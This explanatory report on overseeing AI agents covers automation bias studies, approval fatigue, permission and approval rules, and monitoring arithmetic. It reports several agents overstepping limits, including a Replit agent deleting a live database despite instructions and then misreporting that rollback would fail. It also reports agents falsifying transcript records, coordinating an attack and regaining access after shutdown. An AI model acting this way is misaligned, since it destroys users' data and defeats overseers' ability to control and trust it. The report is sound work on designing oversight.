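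The two reports differ on whether agents managed to falsify records. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all of those it saw were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. The reports may refer to different logs, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

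### What oversight of a group requires

Each agent needs an identity that the deployer issues and other systems can verify. The agents on the message board chose their own names, and one triggered an unwanted action by accidentally impersonating another. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that a person had authorised either of them. At least one agent acted on a signed message without properly checking the signature.

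OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package service. When agents share credentials, a log may not identify which one acted. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research work in early July. IMDA warns that organisations can lose track of the agents they create, so a deployer also needs a register of its agents that names the person responsible for each one.

Overseers also need a record of who delegated what to whom, under what limits, and with what result. Suppose the furniture shop's dispatcher lets a supervising agent spend up to £50 on a delayed delivery. The supervisor passes this limit to one agent that books hauliers and another that rents storage. If each spends £45, both stay within their limits, but the shop has spent £90. A delegation record would show that both limits come from the same £50, and the payment software could then deduct both purchases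 from one budget.

The same record can expose false authority. When an agent receives a "GO", ordinary software could check whether the chain of delegation leads back to a person who was entitled to approve the action. If it leads only to another agent, the software would block the action. The falsified transcripts show why the record has to be kept where the agents cannot edit it.

Stopping the agents in charge may not stop the group. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running, including all the main coordinators of the attack, for reasons METR could not establish. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's package service. Whoever shuts down a group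 therefore has to stop every agent in the chain, cancel their passwords and clear the storage they shared.

One party should be answerable for the whole chain of agents, especially when it crosses company boundaries. If the shop's agent books a haulier's agent, which hires a subcontractor's agent, each company may find that its own agent followed instructions even though the customer's table hasn't arrived. The shop made the promise to the customer, so it is the natural one to answer for the result, and it can require the others by contract to keep records and hand them over when something goes wrong. The shop cannot fully test the combined system in advance because it has no access to the other companies' agents.

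Within a company, the accountable person also needs to receive warnings from every team and have the power to stop the work. At OpenAI, the responders who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later never learned why this mattered. The company has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

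## Why human supervisors miss errors

Experiments suggest that human reviewers often catch only a small share of faults. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch the machine and step in when something unusual happens. Stepping in is the hardest part of the job, and it requires skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, both of which people maintain by doing the routine work. As Mitchell and colleagues describe this irony, operators become less prepared to intervene as systems become more capable.

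Suppose the furniture shop's dispatcher has left ordinary bookings to the agent for a year. It now passes her only the cases it cannot solve, such as when a haulier goes bankrupt with six tables on its lorries. She no longer knows which hauliers will answer the phone on a Saturday, because she has stopped ringing them every week.

### Accepting a result that looks right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and sometimes had a defect that they missed. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but when defective code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and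 were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had that evidence but misread it.

The people who misread the evidence are the only ones who clearly fit the definition of automation bias. The others never had the evidence, so telling them to be more sceptical might not help unless they also knew what to test.

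Practice does not always teach people to stop relying too heavily on an algorithm. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even when they were told how it worked.

People also reject good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment run for the European Commission with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. About a third decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants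 which AI had produced their grades, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Those who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

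Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. More importantly for oversight, participants treated the discriminatory advice with no more suspicion than the fair advice. In interviews, some said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Part of the problem may be that nobody had told them what to correct.

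### Rare errors and routine approvals

People find it hard to stay attentive when there are almost no errors to find. If one supplier payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a clerk who approves 40 a day will see a fraudulent one about every 25 working days. On all the other days, the clerk is right to approve everything. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another had become careless until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which, the user said, "snapped me out of it".

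Frequent approval requests make supervisors more likely to miss errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they engage when they have something substantial to judge. Some of those rejections presumably reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan.

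Anthropic also tested approvals directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%). They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

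Fatigue cannot explain most of these misses, because the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even at the start. The later fall to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who approve without reading get through more of them. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of how developers behave on real projects. Still, even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

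The testers would also have added little to the automated reviewer. It missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

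### Losing track of the work

People who do a job themselves know what has happened so far and what it means for the next step. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. An overseer has to build it deliberately from the agent's plan, its trace and whatever the approval screen shows. Mitchell and colleagues point out that overseers must also keep the agent's goal and earlier actions in mind while using the agent for their own work.

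Supervisors often don't watch an agent while it works. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another gave an agent a task, did something else, and came back only to inspect what it had built.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study of software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a bowel examination. When people watched colonoscopy videos with the software, their eyes travelled significantly less than without it. Looking around less is efficient if the software marks every polyp, but someone who waits for a marker is less likely to notice an unmarked polyp. The gaze measurements do not show whether viewers missed more polyps.

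### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence of skill loss also comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Zhou reports that doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

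The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Other explanations remain, because the patients differed somewhat between the two periods compared, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

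A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
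|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from their results before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The software had made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have depended on it. The two studies make skill loss a reasonable worry, but it remains uncertain how large the loss is, or whether it occurs at all. Doctors in both studies used an aid that marks polyps, which is very different from supervising an agent that does the whole job.

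### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people who hand work to agents get less practice at judging it, so they approve it more quickly and less critically. Developers may then count those approvals as successes when they train or evaluate the next version. That version learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and this weakens human review further.

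The support for this argument is much stronger at some points than at others.

| Claim | Evidence from AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop examining what they approve | Reports by users and vendors of coding agents | Research on complacency with older automation |
| People judge by shortcuts | Experienced developers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests | Chatbot users take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy |
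| Skills decline with use | Mostly users' own accounts | Bainbridge's argument, and early brain-activity research on people writing essays with chatbots |
| Approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | None directly; the paper proposes the mechanism | People prefer chatbots that flatter them |

There is direct evidence that people oversee agents badly, but the evidence that they get worse over months or years comes mainly from older automation and chatbots. Oversight itself may not cause such a decline. If skills fade because a person no longer does the work, they will fade just as fast in someone who delegates it and never checks, so abandoning oversight would not protect those skills.

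Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent carries out a plan that the user must follow as it unfolds. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't explain why people would fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, possibly because they have learned when to step in.

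### When a person improves the result

Some simple algebra shows why a capable reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A reviewer overrules a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

c / f > a / (1 − a)

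To improve on an AI's accuracy, a human reviewer has to be better at telling wrong answers from right ones as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer has to overrule wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which she overrules right ones. At 95% accuracy the ratio has to exceed 19, and at 99% it has to exceed 99.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares two tasks in which the AI was 73% accurate and people saw its answer before giving their own. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so together they did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good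 at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). Combinations did worse than the better of the two on decisions (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, but that gain (g = 0.19) could be due to chance.

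*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up study, gives little support to the idea that newer AI systems work better with people. That idea might have explained why the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. The follow-up covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain errors.

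In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. That resembles approving a single decision more than supervising a long job. Average performance can also understate an overseer's value. A clerk who wrongly delays 20 payments, at a cost of £5 each, and stops one £5,000 fraud has saved the company £4,900, even though most of her interventions were wrong.

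People do best when they have information the machine lacks. The Parliament Magazine article mentions child welfare experts in Britain who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, and drivers who took over when their autonomous cars got into danger.

### Remedies for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support overseers but do not show that these work for people who supervise agents. The available evidence for most of these methods comes from simpler tasks.

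Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor, for example, might write down a diagnosis before opening the agent's notes. Researchers have tested related techniques, known as cognitive forcing functions, with people who receive advice from AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may like systems less when these techniques reduce overreliance. Judging first also means doing part of the work twice, and it suits a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a payment, better than a job with 100 steps. An organisation could require it for a random sample of cases and compare the reviewers' answers with the AI's.

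A second remedy is to plant known errors in the agent's output, as Anthropic did. Unlike an approval rate, this measures reviewers' attention directly, but it takes a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 25 of 50, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Planting also makes errors more common. If one real payment in 1,000 is bad and the company adds 20 planted ones for every 1,000, the clerk sees about four bad payments every five working days instead of one every 25. Anthropic's experiment could not show whether that would keep her alert, because its testers did not know to expect planted commands.

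Breaks and rotation between tasks address fatigue, but Anthropic's figures suggest that even if rotation had kept every tester as attentive as at the start of a session, they would have blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Rotation may help more when reviewers start out attentive.

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent skill loss. The doctors in the Polish study still performed an average of about 34 colonoscopies each without the software in the three months after it arrived. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much practice did not prevent it.

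Feedback might make practice more useful. Zhou's hospital tracks how often each doctor finds adenomas, tells them their figures and helps those with low rates to improve. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance. Participants in the Commission's experiment had complained that they never learned whether their choices were right. Every Friday, the furniture shop could send its dispatcher a list of the bookings she had approved that ended in a failed delivery, with what her screen showed when she approved each one.

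## Permissions and approvals set before an agent acts

Reviewers are more likely to catch a mistake when they see a few well-chosen requests than when they see hundreds. Before an agent starts work, an organisation therefore has to decide what the agent can do (its permissions) and which of those actions need a person's approval (its approval rules). Permissions come first because reviewers never have to check an action the agent cannot take.

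### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. The agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*.

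The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. He recovered the data anyway, but someone who had believed the agent might have given up. An organisation that counts on being able to undo mistakes should test its backups in advance and not rely on what the agent says about them.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. Such accounts are unreliable, and the platform's design is a better explanation. Until then, Replit applications had used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a company blog post quoted by PulseAugur. The agent could therefore delete live records with the access it needed for its ordinary work, and the only safeguard was an instruction.

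Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Development and production* explains that the agent and the published application look up the database's address under the same name, but Replit gives each of them a different address. The agent's sessions connect to the development database, so a mistaken deletion there destroys only test records.

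Some risk remains because an agent's code will run on live data once somebody publishes it. A faulty clean-up routine might delete three test records without anyone noticing, then delete 3,000 real ones after publication. Publishing is therefore a natural point at which to require approval.

### Why a software limit is stronger than an instruction

An instruction such as "do not change the live database" makes the forbidden action less likely, but the model reads it alongside other text, and a long job, a conflicting request or a malicious sentence in a document can outweigh it. A software limit applies after the model has written a tool call. Ordinary code checks whether the agent's credentials allow the tool, target and amount, and runs the call only if they do, whatever the model's reasoning.

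Even a very obedient agent will break an instruction eventually. If it follows a rule 99.9% of the time and meets 1,000 situations in which breaking the rule would help it finish, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building whole applications around limits set in advance. A specification lists the agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and sets the bounds within which they may operate. One layer of software checks the interactions between these parts, and another controls whether the agents may add new parts as they work. Safety then does not depend on "any individual agent's self-restraint". The researchers have built a prototype of some of these mechanisms, which shows that the idea is feasible but not how many failures it would prevent.

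Fixed rules work only where somebody can state the rule exactly. Software can block a payment above £500, but no simple rule identifies an e-mail that will offend a customer. IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions and accepts checks by another model for harms that are hard to define. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) combines both in one policy. It is still worth stating the limits in the agent's instructions, because the agent then spends less time on calls that the software will refuse.

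Limits on an agent's access also need testing. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal information to staff who weren't authorized to see it. The testers logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and covered four areas of the business. Over several messages, they moved from permitted questions to forbidden ones. For example, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

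### Choosing the permissions

The starting point is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For example, IMDA suggests that a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the web. IMDA's framework also advises that nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, an employee who cannot open the payroll files could have an agent open them.

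Least access can make an agent less useful, because it has less information. Stability Solutions, a data company, gives its 26 internal agents as much access to company information as possible. If the engineers plan an upgrade, the agents can tell them about marketing activities that it might disrupt. The company gives an agent that talks to outsiders narrower access. That agent has its own memory, filled with material that the internal agents have selected, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. Because models still choose this material, a fixed list of documents that outsiders may see would be safer.

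Spending caps limit the damage an agent can do when it handles money. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data privacy technology, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employees' records the agent may use and which expenses it may accept, and caps the combined bank transfer at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks anything the credential doesn't allow. The agent receives reference codes instead of salary figures and bank account numbers, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

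A cap on the total still allows errors that keep the total below it. If base salaries come to $200,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay staff by up to $10,000 in a month without expense claims and not exceed the cap. It could also overpay one employee and underpay another by the same amount. Caps on individual payments would limit both kinds of error.

Terminal 3's credential covers one payroll cycle. Expiring credentials are useful because people forget to withdraw access. If a furniture shop gives its agent a haulier's password for one job and never cancels it, a fraudster who takes control of the agent a year later can still use that password.

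Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows that riskier permissions need to expire sooner. When a user allows the agent to modify files, the permission lasts for that session. When a user allows a type of system command, the permission is permanent for the project or command, although system commands can do more damage than most edits. Tencent compensates by monitoring commands as they arrive. If a user has allowed a command that downloads documentation, and a later version has a second command attached that writes a file, CodeBuddy can ask again. This safeguard is sensible, but it works only if CodeBuddy recognises the suspicious command, which isn't necessary when the permission has already expired.

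### A rule for approvals

Within its permissions, an agent still needs rules for when to stop and ask. A review is worth its cost when

p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, L is the loss that remains after the organisation has undone what it can, and k is the cost of the review. Suppose a two-minute review costs £1, 1% of actions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them. The review pays for itself only if a wrong action would cost more than £200. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because reviews also cause delays and reviewers sometimes reject good actions.

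Organisations rarely know these numbers for each action, but they can score the factors that affect them. Severity and reversibility determine L, and uncertainty raises p. In a simple version, severity scores 0 if a mistake would hardly matter, 1 if it would be a nuisance, 2 if it would be serious and 3 if it would be unacceptable, which rules the action out. Otherwise, the action scores another point if it is hard to undo, and another if something about the case is unfamiliar or contradictory. If the total is 0, the agent may go ahead. If it is 1, the agent may go ahead but must notify someone. A total of 2 requires one approval, and 3 or 4 requires two.

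| Action of the furniture shop's agent | Severity | Hard to undo | Uncertain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a haulier for free slots | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| Book a slot with free cancellation and a £40 surcharge | 1 | 0 | 0 | Allowed with notice |
| Refund £300 to a customer | 1 | 1 | 0 | Approval needed |
| Pay £8,000 to a haulier whose bank details have just changed | 2 | 1 | 1 | Two approvals needed |
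| Delete the live order records | 3 | 1 | 0 | Forbidden |

The dispatcher has to get the notice about the booking while she can still cancel for free. If deleting the records is forbidden, the agent should lack the access to do it, since Lemkin's agent made changes despite instructions not to change anything.

The same action can score differently from case to case. If the order record contains a note that the customer is away at weekends, booking a Saturday slot becomes uncertain, so its score rises from 1 to 2 and the dispatcher has to approve the booking. Software can detect many such cases, for example by flagging any order with a delivery note, a new payee or an unusual amount. The agent can also report when it is uncertain, but this should not be the only check, because an agent that has misread a note may not be uncertain about it.

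A second approval helps only if the second reviewer does not simply trust the first. For example, one person at the shop could compare the £8,000 with the invoice while another phones the haulier to confirm its new bank details.

### How Singapore's framework compares

Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, published in May 2026, uses similar factors but gives no formula. Some concern the impact of a mistake, such as reversibility and access to sensitive data, while others concern its likelihood, such as the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside systems. The framework suggests approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own checkpoints.

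The scoring rule above doesn't account for users' own limits, and the shop should let users set them. For instance, a customer might want to approve any surcharge above £20. These limits should only be able to make the rules stricter. Otherwise, a customer could exempt her own refunds from review.

The framework also lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Under the scoring rule, a routine e-mail confirming a new date would score 1, because it is hard to undo but an error would matter little. That seems better for the shop, whose dispatcher would otherwise have to approve an e-mail for every booking.

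Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, sorts those requests into three tiers by severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
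| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a cross-section of tier 1 cases biweekly. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but whether they are depends on who requests them. If an impostor requests a new password for an employee's account, the company can change the password again, but it cannot take back files the impostor has copied. Asking the user to confirm the action doesn't prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming. Dayos does not score uncertainty, but a rule that did could refer a reset request to an engineer when it came from an unfamiliar device.

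It also helps to ask whether a person can realistically review each step. If not, as with driving decisions, the organisation has to either automate the action within firm limits or keep it away from the agent.

### How many reviewers the rule needs

Suppose a larger company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, which would require 42 full-time reviewers working eight hours each without breaks. In Anthropic's sample of agents' tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the company reviewed only that share, its staff would have 80 actions to review each day, which would take 2 hours 40 minutes. Even at ten minutes per action, the company would need fewer than two full-time reviewers.

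The time saved depends on how accurately the software sorts the actions. If it recognises 95% of the irreversible actions, four a day go through without review, or about 1,000 in a working year. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,920, reviewers receive about 198 more requests a day, and their daily work rises from under three hours to about nine.

Actions are hard to sort because whether they can be reversed rarely depends on the tool alone. The same deletion command is harmless on a test database and disastrous on a live one without a backup. A haulier's booking may be free to cancel until noon on Friday but not afterwards. The label therefore has to depend on the target and the time as well as the command. The company should also treat any unclassified action as irreversible. IMDA goes further and suggests blocking new kinds of action until an approval policy covers them.

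Many small reversible steps can also add up to real harm. If an agent postpones delivery of a customer's table by two days, it can easily reverse the change, so it doesn't need approval. But if it does this five times, the customer has waited ten extra days, which can't be undone. The shop could catch this pattern by limiting the total number of changes, for example by requiring approval for the second change to any order, or once the agent has changed 50 orders in an hour.

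Undoing mistakes takes time too. If 1% of the 9,920 reversible actions are wrong and each takes 15 minutes to find and correct, the company needs about 25 hours of work a day, or three full-time employees. The calculation of review capacity does not include these employees, but the company still has to pay them.

### What an approval request must show

A request that reads "Rebook delivery for Saturday? Approve / Reject" gives the dispatcher no basis for a decision. A better one would show that the agent wants to move the delivery from Thursday to Saturday for £40, with free cancellation until Friday noon. It would also show that the usual haulier has a slot on Wednesday at no extra cost, and that the customer is away at weekends, according to a year-old note. The dispatcher could read this in 20 seconds and would probably phone the customer.

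IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. It also suggests matching the type of response to the decision. A reviewer can simply accept or reject access to a database, but should be able to edit a plan, and might have to write a reason before deciding on a high-risk action. A confidence score can help if the organisation has checked it against results. About nine in ten of the actions that the agent scores at 90% should be right.

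CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. In one example, it proposes a database backup and explains that it will compress the copy, put the date in the file name and leave the original unchanged. The explanation omits that a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first, because the file name contains only the date. Ordinary code should therefore fill in the essential facts, such as the target, the amount and any file that the action would replace, with the agent's explanation beside them.

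An approval should cover only the action that the reviewer saw. If, after the dispatcher approves, the agent switches hauliers or the surcharge rises to £60, the software should cancel the approval and request a new one.

The reviewer must also be able to say no. If the agent cancels the old booking before it asks the dispatcher to approve Saturday, a refusal leaves the customer with no delivery, and the dispatcher will feel obliged to agree. The agent must therefore ask for approval before the first step that removes an alternative. The dispatcher also needs enough time to decide, and her manager must not count every refusal as a delay she caused.

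IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default when supervisors are unreachable. This is safe for a refund, but waiting can do harm in other cases, such as when a table is in a lorry that has to leave. The shop should name a second person who can decide, and choose in advance what the agent does if neither person replies.

### Earning fewer approvals

New agents usually need more approvals than established ones. Under the principle of earned autonomy, an organisation relaxes its approval requirements only after an agent has proved reliable. Cheng and colleagues describe four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act alone within set policies. They hold that an agent should move up a stage only after it has demonstrated reliability. Their example, an agent that answers customers' e-mails, illustrates the idea but does not test it.

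How long a record has to be depends on how often the organisation can tolerate an error. If an agent has made no serious mistakes so far, the number of checked cases needed for 95% confidence that its error rate is below p is about

n = 3 / (p × c)

where c is again the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the shop can accept one seriously wrong refund in 1,000. With perfect reviewers it needs 3,000 refunds without a serious error, which takes 150 working days at 20 refunds a day. If the reviewers catch only half of the errors, it needs 6,000. A long list of approvals from people with approval fatigue is therefore poor evidence that the agent was right.

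The formula also shows that some actions are too rare for an agent to earn full autonomy over them this way. If the shop pays a haulier with new bank details twice a month, collecting 3,000 cases would take 125 years. Such payments should therefore continue to require two approvals, however well the agent handles refunds.

Organisations can relax the rules in small steps. The shop might let the agent refund up to £50 without approval, then £100, while still checking a random sample. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, took a similar approach when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. GovTech is now extending access to other agencies and plans to include contractors later, with a list of approved connections. It also found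 approvals burdensome, so it began letting agents run some commands inside a sandbox without asking.

An agent's record under supervision may not predict what happens when supervision ends, because customers adapt. Once they learn that a shop's agent refunds £50 without a human check, more of them may falsely claim that their table arrived scratched, and the error rate can rise even though the agent has not changed.

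The rules for restoring approvals should be set before anyone relaxes them. One seriously harmful error or a sign of tampering should be enough to restore them. For smaller errors, a shop whose agent issues refunds can set a threshold. If the shop tolerates one wrong refund in 1,000 and the agent errs at exactly that rate, checking 500 refunds a month will find two or more errors in about 9% of months, but three or more in only 1.4%. Three errors would therefore be a good reason to restore approvals. The shop can act quickly because a few weeks of unnecessary approvals usually cost less than a few weeks of bad refunds. On Zheng and colleagues' separate scales, restoring approvals changes only the agent's permission level.

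### When the old record no longer applies

An agent's track record is weaker evidence after a model update, even if the new model is better on average. Suppose an update cuts the agent's error rate from 2% to 1%. It might do so by fixing errors in 1.5% of cases and introducing new ones in another 0.5%. Staff know to look out for the old mistakes, but nobody has seen the new ones yet.

IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which changes trigger a review. A small change to the agent's instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or wider autonomy may need a full one. Someone also has to notice the change, which is difficult when a supplier runs the model and updates it on its own schedule. At PwC Singapore, a central team monitors the model behind the firm's report-writing agents and manages updates, so individual users do not have to.

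After an update, the shop can run the 3,000 old refund requests through the new model in a sandbox and have people review only the cases where the old and new models disagree. If they disagree on 4%, people would have 120 cases to review, which would take ten hours at five minutes each. This comparison will miss any mistake that both models make, and it can't show how a customer would have replied to a different message. The shop should therefore also require approval again for the first few hundred live refunds.

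A new task calls for more caution than an update, because there may be no old cases to replay. An agent that has handled thousands of refunds for late deliveries has shown that it can read dates and apply a price list. If the shop now asks it to settle claims for damaged furniture, it has to judge photographs and decide whether a scratch happened during delivery or in the customer's home. Its record on refunds is almost no evidence that it can do this, so a person should approve every damage payment at first, while the agent keeps the permissions it has earned for late-delivery refunds.

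## Monitoring, stopping and auditing agents at work

Even an agent with well-chosen permissions will sometimes do harm within them. The damage then depends partly on how soon somebody notices and stops it:

harm before a stop = actions per minute × harmful share × harm per action × minutes to detect and halt

Suppose a large retailer's agent rebooks ten deliveries a minute. A haulier changes the date format in its messages, and the agent starts booking the wrong day for 3% of customers, which costs the retailer £40 each time. If staff need four hours to notice the problem and halt the agent, the retailer loses 10 × 0.03 × £40 × 240 = £2,880. Halving the error rate would reduce the loss to £1,440, and halting the original agent within 20 minutes would reduce it to £240.

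Halving any of the four factors halves the harm, but it is often better to work on faster detection because it has more room to improve. A simple alarm can cut detection time from four hours to 20 minutes, while making the agent twelve times as accurate might take a new model.

A better agent can also take longer to catch. An alarm set to go off after six wrong bookings does so after about 20 minutes with the original agent and 40 minutes with the better one, and the retailer has lost £240 either way. After the alarm, the original agent still costs the retailer £12 a minute until staff halt it. If that takes half an hour, the retailer loses another £360, more than it lost before the alarm.

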